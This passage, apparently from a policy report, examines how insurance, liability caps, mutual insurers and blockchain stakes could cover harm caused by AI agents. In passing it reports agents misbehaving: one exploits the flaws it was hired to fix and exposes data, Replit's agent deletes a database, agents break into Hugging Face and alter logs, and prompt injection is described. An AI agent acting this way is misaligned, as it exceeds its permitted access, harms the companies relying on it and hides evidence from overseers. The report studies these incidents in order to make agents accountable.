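- CG 40 47 excludes injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, if they arise out of generative AI.
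- CG 40 48 excludes only the personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes injury and damage from products the business has sold or work it has finished.

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the broadest exclusion form defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. This definition covers the models behind most AI agents. The exclusion's phrase "arising out of" is also broad. If a builder used AI for one cost estimate, the exclusion might apply to a later claim about the building.

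Nobody seems to know how many businesses have lost cover because of AI exclusions. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, cites a count by the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage of 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by 31 July, 2,369 of them in force. These records are regulatory filings, and one filing may affect many policies or none. AIG, for example, obtained permission to use an exclusion but said it had no plans to do so. A Verisk executive who helped write the exclusion forms did not know how many insurers had adopted them.

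Gregory Allen, a former adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that the exclusions threaten the spread of AI. He singles out wording from the insurer W.R. Berkley that excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under this wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI.

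The exclusions can improve safety when an operator has enough money to cover the harm it causes. An operator with $20 million that loses its silent cover has to pay for a $10 million loss itself, so it has good reason to buy the check. The small operator again risks only $2 million, so it skips the check, and its victim can collect at most $2 million.

### Cyber policies and agents that already have access

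Businesses usually buy separate cyber policies for damage inside computer systems. Coverage includes ransoms, lost business, repairs, investigations and legal costs, but most policies pay only after a security event, such as an outsider breaking in or an employee opening files without permission.

An AI agent can do the same damage with access that the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of the flaws, moves through the company's systems and exposes private data. No hacker is involved and the agent's initial access was authorised, so the insurer may refuse to pay. Replit's agent also already had access to the database it deleted. The Hugging Face break-in looked much more like an ordinary cyber claim, at least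 from the victim's side, because the agents used leaked login details.

Allen mentions a review, written with input from about 700 heads of corporate security, that told them to check how their policies define "user". If the word covers only employees and contractors, a policy may not pay for what an agent does. It is also unclear whether a cyber policy covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. The attacker gets an agent with legitimate access to do the damage, without ever entering the system.

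Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their policies instead of excluding AI. QBE says its policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that result from AI, which it describes as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk". Beazley says it is developing new cover as risks emerge. MSIG's head of cyber for North America says insurers will have to keep reviewing their wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks by itself. QBE's approach works for attacks on a company, but Snape argues in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance* that seeing AI mainly as a tool for attackers is becoming outdated, now that companies let agents act inside their own systems. Some insurers are discussing exclusions for costly decisions by an agent that was working as designed, and for failures of a single model that affect many companies at once.

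### Policies written for AI

A few companies sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has offered a policy called aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for the model, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Armilla's policies, backed by two syndicates at Lloyd's of London, cover poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per customer.

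In October 2024, AXA XL extended its cyber policy to cover tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. Most small operators run their agents on somebody else's model, so they cannot use this cover. AXA XL can check a customer's own model much more easily than a rented one.

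AIUC, which covers up to $50 million, comes closest to the insurer that verifies the check. It requires customers to be certified under AIUC-1, its safety standard for agents, and outside assessors test them every three months. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs became a policyholder in February 2026. Fortune (2025) reports that one of AIUC's founders was an early employee of Anthropic and another was chief operating officer of METR, which later reviewed the Hugging Face break-in. A customer could still pass the quarterly test and give its agent wider permissions the next day. Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million, wants to address this by monitoring every agent a company runs, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

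These limits are high enough to cover the small operator's $10 million loss but far too low for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks in 2025, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. Unless it passes some of the risk to other insurers, a captive resembles a coal company's self-bond, because the money still comes from the company that caused the harm.

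It is hard to judge how well any of these policies work. Allen describes the market in detail but gives no example of a claim paid under an AI-specific policy, although he reports that Abraham and Sharkey have found ordinary policies paying some AI claims. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They relied mainly on public material such as product pages, and warn that an insurer's contract may cover less than its marketing suggests.

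### Pricing cover from a record of the agent's actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing insurance for AI agents by the episode, much as a car insurer can price by the mile. An episode is one task for one customer, together with the log of everything the agent did.

1. Software sorts each logged action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
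2. It scores the action by how far damage could spread, how uncertain the situation was, how late in the task it came and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It multiplies the result by how hard the action is to undo, so merely reading a file scores zero.
3. It combines the average score with the worst scores and converts the total into the chance of a claim.
4. It works out the expected claim from that chance, the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

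The formula for the last step is

*expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is a discount for how clearly the loss can be traced to the agent, and *ρ* is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* is the deductible, *C* is the policy limit, and *E* is the average over possible losses. Suppose an episode has a 1% chance of a $300,000 loss, with *v* at 0.8, *ρ* at 10%, a $50,000 deductible and a $200,000 limit. The loss above the deductible is $250,000, which exceeds the limit, so the expected claim is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $200,000, or $1,440. The premium adds a margin for expenses and a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes.

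Xu and colleagues tested insurance pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes and 1,000 real records of coding agents. In the simulation, a flat price for all customers of a product differed from the expected claim by an average of $17,700 per episode. Basing the price on the agent's record and the customer's circumstances cut the error to $569. The flat price also overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode. As those customers left, the remaining customers were riskier on average, so the price had to rise.

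Large losses fell only when the software combined better prices with using its scores to send risky actions for review or confine them to a sandbox. On the real coding records, these controls cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, with 19% of episodes reviewed. A panel of AI reviewers gave the same protection but had to review 51% of episodes.

No large set of claims exists for AI agents, so Xu and colleagues calculated these losses from their own rules, with amounts based on 31 public cases. The record-based price uses much of the same information as those rules, which partly explains its small error. Experts accepted 295 of 300 labels produced by the rules, which suggests that the rules are sensible but does not confirm the dollar amounts. The scores were also a weak guide to danger in 5,000 real coding records, where they would rank a bad run as riskier than a good one about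 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Record-based pricing works only for agents with a fixed job and limited permissions, since an insurer needs comparable records to learn from. That restriction could be useful because it gives operators a financial reason to limit what their agents may do. This pricing also rewards operators for keeping logs, whereas a law that makes liability depend on what the operator knew discourages them from doing so.

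### Few claims and fast-changing models

Insurers have little past experience to use in setting prices. Allen notes that known AI losses range from C$812 for Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so an average is of almost no use to an insurer. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market about AI and found that most answers were based on opinion instead of data. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, adds that agents leave sparse records and do not always behave the same way twice, so even a known incident can be hard to reconstruct.

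Models also change before insurers can gather much evidence about them. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents like the small operator's, and its customers switch to a new model every three months. Over those three months, it would expect five losses if nobody ran the check and about one if everybody did. That would tell the insurer only a little about the model, and its customers would no longer be using it. Insurers also have limited access to some of the most capable models. Allen cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that restricted releases and outdated public tests had left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

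### One model failing at many customers

Insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, because total claims then stay close to the average each year. Agents that share a model can fail together, which Leung and colleagues consider the clearest new problem that AI creates for insurers.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents that all have the safety check. Each year, each agent has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 million loss, so the insurer expects 50 losses and collects $500 million in fair premiums. If the agents fail independently, the insurer will almost never pay for more than 75 losses in a year, or $750 million. If one shared flaw causes every failure, the insurer has a 0.5% chance each year of owing $100 billion and otherwise owes nothing.

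The expected claims are the same in both cases, but the second insurer needs far more money in reserve. If holding capital costs 5% a year, holding $100 billion would cost $5 billion a year, or $500,000 per agent, which is ten times the fair premium. Real portfolios fall between these extremes, but even a small chance of a shared failure could make full cover very expensive. AIUC's report includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, though the scenario is not a forecast.

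A flaw in a shared model also weakens the incentive that premiums provide. Each operator can run its own checks, but only the developer can repair the model, and the developer is not the insurer's customer. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over its customer's right to sue. But if the customer has accepted a cap on the developer's liability, the insurer may recover no more than a year's fees.

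### Do insurers make their customers safer?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can often control risk better than government regulators. Insurers have their own money at stake and collect data from many customers. They can charge careful customers less, turn careless ones away and advise the rest on preventing losses. LawAI, a research group, points out that when customers are safer, an insurer can attract more business with lower premiums and, once it has sold a policy, keep whatever it saves on claims.

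Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are more sceptical in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), arguing that insurers often lack the information or incentive to do this. Finding out which precautions work costs money, and rival insurers can use the findings. An insurer that asks difficult questions may also lose customers to rivals that don't.

Cyber insurance offers evidence for both sides. According to *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, cyber insurers question applicants in detail about their security and charge less to those with good safeguards. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password) standard. But businesses had other reasons to adopt it, including cyberattacks, so its spread is weak evidence of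 insurers' influence.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff's 2025 study of the history of cyber insurance was much more critical, as Allen reports. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which arguably financed further attacks. An insurer saves money by paying a $1 million ransom to avoid $3 million of repairs, even though criminals may spend the ransom on attacking somebody else.

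As the ransoms show, an insurer tries to reduce the claims it pays, which can be much smaller than the harm its customers do. Better information would not solve this problem. If a victim never finds out whose agent caused the damage, or decides not to sue, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to demand more care. Insurance can help when an operator lacks the money to cover the harm, but it cannot make up for gaps in liability.

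The record of cyber insurance supports the sceptics, mainly because insurers could not see how their customers ran their systems. Detailed logs could make AI agents easier to inspect, but operators would have to share the logs, and insurers would have to refuse to insure operators that did not.

### Allen's remedies

Allen makes four recommendations. The first is a shared database of AI incidents, because no single insurer sees enough of them. Companies would report ordinary incidents voluntarily and anonymously, with some protection from enforcement, as American pilots have done with near misses since 1976. They would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who otherwise doubt that insurers improve safety, also want regulators to require standard incident reports. The database would be most useful if companies also reported how much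 they used their agents.

Second, Allen wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be, and to set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar rule for cyber risks from 2020. Some insurers would probably respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least learn of the exclusion before an accident.

His third proposal is for the government to cover part of the largest losses, on the model of American nuclear law. The fourth is to license independent organisations that verify AI systems against safety standards. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 that allows up to five of them in a pilot from July 2027. Companies can take part voluntarily, and courts will give weight to a successful verification if someone sues. A bill in Ohio would go further by presuming that a verified company is not liable, unless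 the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as deceiving the verifier. The nonprofit Fathom developed the licensing idea and paid for Allen's report.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks paid the agencies that gave their risky mortgage securities high ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that the state would license the verifiers, and that both state plans bar verifiers' staff from working for or owning shares in the companies they verify. That removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a verifier would still depend on fees from companies that could take their business elsewhere. An insurer that relied on a bad verification would lose its own money, so it would have a stronger reason than a developer to choose strict verifiers.

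Legal protection would also attract companies that already have reason to run the safety check. Even complete immunity from lawsuits would save the small operator only about $40,000 a year, so it would not spend $100,000 on the check to get it. A company with $10 million or more already has enough at risk to run the check. Immunity would save it the remaining $50,000 a year in expected liability, so it would sign up if verification cost less than that, but it would not become any safer.

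## Compulsory insurance for nuclear power and a similar plan for AI companies

Allen's proposal that the government help pay for the largest AI losses follows American nuclear law. In the 1950s, companies were discouraged from building nuclear power stations because an accident could have cost more than any electricity company or insurer could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires reactor owners to buy insurance, and they now also have to help pay for accidents at each other's reactors. In return, the Act limits their liability.

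### The layers of cover

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025.

1. **Private insurance.** Each reactor site must carry $500 million of cover for harm to outsiders. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, and the average site pays it about $1.5 million a year.
2. **Shared payments.** If an accident does more than $500 million of harm, every owner pays a share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor.
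3. **Surcharge.** If that money looks likely to run out, owners owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. **Congress.** Beyond this point the owners owe nothing, and Congress has to decide whether victims need further relief.

The scheme includes 95 reactors, so the most it can pay for one accident is

*$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) = about $16.3 billion*

The owners have promised about 97% of that money but have not set it aside in a fund. They would pay only after an accident and, according to the American Nuclear Society, in yearly instalments. This resembles the self-bonds that failed in Wyoming's coal industry, but it is safer because many owners share the obligation, so one bankruptcy would not eliminate all of the money.

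The US government's role is smaller than some AI proposals suggest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes the top layer as covered by the government, but Congress has committed only to considering relief. Governments contribute more under the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the convention's minimum layers as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from several states together, so governments supply more than half.

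### What insurers paid after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available for claims, and coverage was available to pregnant women and families with young children by the time the governor advised them to leave the area. Insurers advanced money for living expenses, and some families later returned what they had not spent. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and settled a class action over residents' economic losses.

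Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The early payments show that compulsory insurance can get money to victims within days, whereas no compensation had been reported months after the Hugging Face break-in. But the total was about half of what the insurers had available, so the accident did not test whether owners would pay for each other's disasters.

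### How the shared bill gives owners a reason to watch one another

According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), owners of large reactors pay an equal share for each one. The owner of a single large reactor therefore owes up to $166 million, including the surcharge, whether the accident happens at its own plant or elsewhere in the country.

Suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole pool. The owner of one reactor would expect to pay about $17,000 a year in shared payments for accidents at its own plant and about $1.6 million a year for accidents at the other 94. The owner therefore has a strong interest in how well other owners run their plants.

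A reactor owner would still prefer somebody else to monitor other companies' plants, because an owner that paid to make another company's reactor safer would get about 1% of the saving in shared payments, and the rest would go to other owners. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island, addresses this problem by inspecting plants and sharing good practice on behalf of all owners. Reddy writes that INPO emerged partly because owners realised that other companies' negligence could cost them money.

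Insurance gives INPO some of its power. Federal rules require $1.06 billion of cover at each site for stabilising and cleaning up the plant itself, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, sells it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) notes that NEIL's members must join INPO, so an owner that left INPO would risk losing insurance it needs to operate. When one electricity company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

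It is hard to say how much of this is due to shared liability. Owners also feared that a second accident would turn the public against every nuclear plant and bring stricter regulation. Trout counts both fears among the reasons self-regulation worked, and both would have existed without the Act. INPO is good evidence that companies in one industry can police each other, but weaker evidence that shared liability made them do it.

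### Is the cap a subsidy?

If a reactor accident did $100 billion of harm, victims or taxpayers would bear about $84 billion of it under the scheme. Critics call this a subsidy because owners don't pay for the risk they run.

The subsidy's value depends mostly on how likely such an accident is. If the chance is 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy is $8.4 million per reactor. If it is 1 in 100,000, the subsidy is $840,000. Published estimates also differ widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 in 2008.

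Critics add that the cap weakens the incentive to take care. The equal split weakens it even more. If an owner with one reactor and $5 billion in assets had an accident that did $16 billion of harm to outsiders, ordinary liability would cost it all $5 billion. Under the Act it would owe $166 million, about a thirtieth as much.

Trout defends the cap on the grounds that a company can never pay more than it owns. With compulsory insurance and a cap set well above that amount, victims would be better off than under unlimited liability. In the example, they would collect $16 billion instead of $5 billion. Insurance without a cap would also be too expensive to buy.

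The defence is convincing about compensating victims but not about making owners careful, because no single owner has anything close to $16 billion at risk under the scheme. An owner could still lose its own reactor, and it has to satisfy inspectors from the federal regulator, its insurers and INPO. The Act works as a safety measure only if their inspections make up for the weaker liability.

### Trout's plan for insurable disasters

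Trout would apply the nuclear model to what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer of an advanced model would be strictly liable for them. It would also be exclusively liable, meaning that victims could not sue the companies using the model. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to buy insurance. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

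Exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper, because only one company has to insure against each accident. The insurance requirement is partly a remedy for overconfidence. Developers that underestimate the danger spend less on safety and may get ahead of more cautious rivals. Required insurance makes them pay a premium based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own.

Price-Anderson makes the companies that run reactors liable, while Trout's plan would make the companies that build AI models liable. OpenAI both built and ran the agents that broke into Hugging Face, but often one company builds the model and another runs the agent. Under Trout's plan, an operator that gave an agent control of a power grid without any safeguards would owe victims nothing. Trout argues that operators can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. But operators still decide what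 an agent has permission to do, and limiting those permissions is often the cheapest way to limit the damage.

Contracts could also undo the arrangement. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that a company with exclusive liability can usually still recover money from others by agreement. A developer could pay the victims and then use terms like those in OpenAI's services agreement to recover the cost from the company that built an application on its model. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow that.

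### The state as last insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government guarantee for losses that no insurer would cover. A developer would pay a fee each time it trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power. If a training run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million.

Weil's punitive damages are meant to impose the same expected cost as this fee. However, a developer with $5 billion could pay the fee but not a $10 billion award. The guarantee would be worthless in an extinction because no government would be left to pay it, but the fee would still discourage developers from risking one.

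The nuclear industry once paid the government for a similar guarantee. Trout criticises those fees because officials multiplied a plant's maximum power by a fixed rate, so a careful operator paid as much as a careless one for a plant of the same size. The AI fee would depend on risk, which the government would assess by regularly surveying experts, including the developers' own, instead of sending inspectors.

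A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts put the chance of a disaster above 1 in 1,000, but the average prediction was that only 15% would, those 30% earn the bonus. Experts tend to think their own view is more common than others realise, so each expects to do best by reporting it honestly.

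Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. Trout would ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and have independent experts greatly outnumber developers. The first measure creates another problem, because a developer could gain by exaggerating the danger of its rivals' models. The method also rewards experts for reporting what they believe, but their beliefs may still be wrong.

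The fees would help pay for safety research. Every developer benefits from this research, so each would like the others to fund it. Trout proposes that the government add more money to projects with several backers. Under the matching formula, called quadratic funding, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no extra money.

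### A mutual insurer owned by AI companies

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed that the leading AI companies form a mutual insurer. It would enforce safety standards, fund joint research and have members review each other's incidents. Trout, Kvist and Dattani argue that courts are too slow, and that most lawsuits end in settlements that lawyers draft without experts finding out what went wrong.

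All three work for the insurance company AIUC, which could gain from a law that gave insurers a larger role. Trout wrote the two 2024 papers before joining the company.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how a law could lead to the creation of a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. It would not let them use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

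Ordinary insurers probably would not sell that much cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that the market would fail somewhere beyond $500 million, and that even a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.3% for the average nuclear site. At the AI rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A mutual should be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members. The main reason for a developer to join is the threat that, if developers refused to form a mutual, the government could force ordinary insurers to cover them jointly at a higher price.

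The $2 billion would do little about the judgment-proof problem, since a developer with $50 billion could pay that much by itself. Sharing the loss could even make such a developer less careful, because if six members split a $2 billion loss equally, the one responsible would pay only $333 million. The mutual would therefore have to improve safety by inspecting members and charging riskier ones more. Trout accepts that insurers may be able to base premiums only on rough measures, such as the size of a developer's operations. Such premiums would discourage developers from expanding too fast but would not reward them for being careful.

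### Making the rest of the industry pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a way to cover losses larger than one developer can pay. The responsible developer would normally pay until it ran out of money, and the other leading developers would cover the rest. Companies judged riskier, by measures such as computing power and revenue, would pay more.

Under Friedman's rule, if a developer with $50 billion causes $100 billion of harm, it pays all $50 billion and the other developers split the rest. With five others splitting it equally, each pays $10 billion. A precaution that lowers the chance of this disaster by 0.1 percentage points is then worth $50 million to the responsible developer and $10 million to each of the others. An equal split among all six, on the Price-Anderson model, would charge the responsible developer only $16.7 billion, so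 the same precaution would be worth about $17 million to it. Friedman's rule is better on this point because it gives rivals an incentive without reducing the responsible developer's.

The drawback is that the liable developer goes bankrupt before the other developers pay. Friedman worries that its staff and technology might then go to a less careful company or a foreign competitor. The law could instead make the other developers pay sooner and treat their money as a loan to the liable developer.

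| | Who pays | Who checks | Limit | Why a company would join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Reactor owners | Federal regulator, insurers and INPO | About $16.3 billion per accident | It cannot run a reactor otherwise |
| Trout's compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers or a mutual | A cap on the developer's liability | The law requires it |
| Trout's state guarantee | Developers, through fees, and taxpayers if those fall short | Surveyed experts | No fixed amount | The law requires it for large training runs |
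| Mutual insurer | Member companies | The mutual and other members | Cover of $2 billion or more in Trout's 2025 version | It costs less than the alternative |
| Friedman's shared liability | The responsible developer, then the others | Other developers | What the industry can pay | The law requires it |

### Where the comparison with nuclear power fails

The regulator knows where every American reactor is and who holds its licence, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, others can run copies on computers the developer doesn't know about. A mutual could not inspect those copies or switch them off, and a foreign developer could publish a model without joining the mutual. Under Trout's fee on training, an American developer would at least have to pay before releasing a model, but the fee could not be imposed on a foreign developer either.

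Reactors also change slowly, so Price-Anderson can work with amounts that the regulator adjusts for inflation every five years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. An annual risk survey could be out of date before a developer paid the fee.

The insurers at Three Mile Island knew which plant had failed and which families lived nearby. Damage from an AI system can spread across many countries without anyone knowing which model caused it, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" for insurance purposes. Trout's definition would be especially hard to apply because it includes events that could have been catastrophic but were not. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies to critics of the nuclear comparison that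 they are thinking of nuclear weapons, while it compares AI to nuclear power stations. This reply does not resolve the difficulty, because an accident at a power station is also a single event in a known place.

Competition law is a further obstacle. AI developers compete directly, and a group that set safety standards together could use them to delay a rival's product. A new company might also have to buy compulsory insurance from its established competitors. Friedman thinks courts would allow genuine cooperation on safety, but suggests an explicit antitrust exemption to remove any doubt. Zephyr Teachout, in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), sees such requests for immunity from collusion laws as part of an effort by AI companies to escape the law altogether. A narrow exemption would meet part of that objection, for example one that covered safety tests and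 incident reports but not release dates or prices. Trout also suggests that regulators control a monopoly insurer's premiums.

The 1957 liability cap led companies to build reactors they might not otherwise have built. AI companies are already investing heavily without a cap, so the public would gain less by offering one. AI companies may find a cap more attractive if the Trump administration's support for liability leads to new laws, though Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflict over who should pay.

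The worst losses would exceed any pool of this size. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost $125 billion and the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A fund as large as the nuclear one would cover 13% of Katrina's cost and 0.1% of the pandemic's. Catastrophe bonds could add some money. Investors put up cash in advance, earn high interest and lose their money if the disaster happens. This cash would be available after an accident even if the whole AI industry was in financial trouble. But it is expensive, and such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market.

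Governments are likely to help victims of a large disaster whether or not they have promised to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, and the US Congress created a government guarantee for it. The guarantee is in effect a subsidy, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that it has encouraged moral hazard. A government that backed AI developers could avoid some of this by charging them in advance and requiring safety measures in return. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of AI models, which no private inspector could obtain.

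## Staked deposits that pay out when an agent breaks a rule

A nuclear-style pool collects most of its money after an accident, once somebody has worked out who was responsible, whereas a stake is put up in advance. The agent's owner locks a deposit in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). If somebody proves that the owner broke a stated rule, the program takes some or all of the deposit (cryptocurrency users call this "slashing"). Nobody has to sue and the owner cannot refuse to pay, but it is hard to find rules that a program can check.

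### How Ethereum slashes validators

Stakes work best on Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ether (ETH). Its validators are computers that propose blocks of transactions and vote on the blocks that others propose. The owner of a validator locks up at least 32 ETH, worth about $86,000 in early October 2026, and earns more ether when the validator does its job. According to Ethereum's *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator can be slashed for three faults:

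- proposing two different blocks for the same slot, the twelve-second turn in which one validator may add a block;
- voting for two candidates for the same block;
- casting a vote that "surrounds" an earlier one, which amounts to rewriting history.

Each fault leaves two contradictory messages signed by the same validator. Any computer can check them, and the check doesn't depend on what the owner intended or how much damage followed.

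The network first destroys 1/4,096 of the validator's balance. That is about 0.008 ETH on 32 ETH and, as Chorus One's *Ethereum’s Pectra Upgrade* works out, 0.5 ETH on the maximum balance of 2,048 ETH. It then removes the validator over 36 days and charges it throughout as if it had failed to vote. On day 18 it adds a "correlation penalty", which grows when many validators fail together. eth2book's *Slashing* gives the formula as

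*penalty = min(B, 3 × F × B / T)*

where *B* is the validator's stake, *F* is all the stake belonging to validators slashed in the 18 days before and after, and *T* is all the stake on the network.

| Share of all stake at fault | Correlation penalty on 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| One validator | Almost nothing |
| 1% | 0.96 ETH |
| 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| One third or more | 32 ETH |

One validator that contradicts itself does little harm, but a third of them doing so at once could be an attack. The formula also gives owners a reason to run different software from everyone else. Operators of AI agents currently have no similar reason to use different models, although agents that share a model can also fail together.

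Slashing is rare. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) counted 248 cases up to 15 May 2023, and in 81% of them the network identified the fault within ten slots, or two minutes. Rated's *Slashings*, a running tally, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 incidents and puts the ether lost at 0.001% of all ether staked. According to eth2book, almost every case happened because an owner ran the same validator on two machines. In September 2025, for example, the network slashed 39 validators belonging to the staking company Ankr, which SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) attributes to errors in handling their keys.

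These small numbers are some evidence that a program can catch a narrowly defined fault within minutes and punish it without a dispute. They are only weak evidence that slashing deters attacks, because properly run software never commits these faults anyway.

Slashing does not punish other kinds of harm. *MetaMask unstakes $1.4B of ETH after validator rewards stolen* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing 17,000 validators after a security incident. Stealing a validator's rewards is not one of the three faults, so slashing does not help the people who lost them.

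### Verifiable agent insurance, step by step

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) applies the same idea to AI agents. Its system is closer to a bond than to insurance, because the company that builds and runs the agent (the provider) puts up its own money.

1. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, for example that its email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It also sets a fixed payout, say 0.1 ETH (about $270). It records digital fingerprints of the rule and the list on the blockchain, so it cannot change them later without anyone noticing.
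2. The provider deposits a reserve to back the promise for all its users. A reserve of 1 ETH would cover ten payouts.
3. While the agent works, recording software logs each tool it uses, the instructions it gives the tool, the result and any permission the user grants. After every entry, the software signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. It also posts fingerprints to the blockchain, by default every ten entries or 30 seconds. The log itself may contain private data, so it stays with the provider.
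4. A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts down a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The smart contract sets the payout aside from the reserve.
5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and runs the promised rule on it.
6. If the agent broke the rule, the contract pays the user and returns the bond. If it did not, the provider keeps the bond. If the log is missing or altered, the user wins by default.

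Winning by default matters because the provider holds the evidence, and agents sometimes alter records, as some did in the Hugging Face break-in. Hua and colleagues filed 16 test challenges on a working blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted an incriminating entry before posting any fingerprints, and the user won only in the case where the user had kept a signed fingerprint. The payouts were worth less than a hundredth of a cent, so the tests show that the software works but don't show how people behave when real money is at stake.

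### How many violations it catches

Hua and colleagues wrote promises for three sets of test tasks and checked those promises against records of agents at work. They also tried a version in which agents asked for permission in a fixed format and the software logged more detail.

| Test | Setting | Runs with violations | Caught from ordinary records | Caught from structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
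| AgentDojo | Banking, office and travel tasks with planted malicious instructions | 427 | 93% | Not retested |
| τ³-bench | Airline and shop customer service | 274 | 18% | 60% |
| ClawsBench | Office work in simulated services | 8 | 38% | 38% |
| All | | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% |

The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, or 7.4% with structured records.

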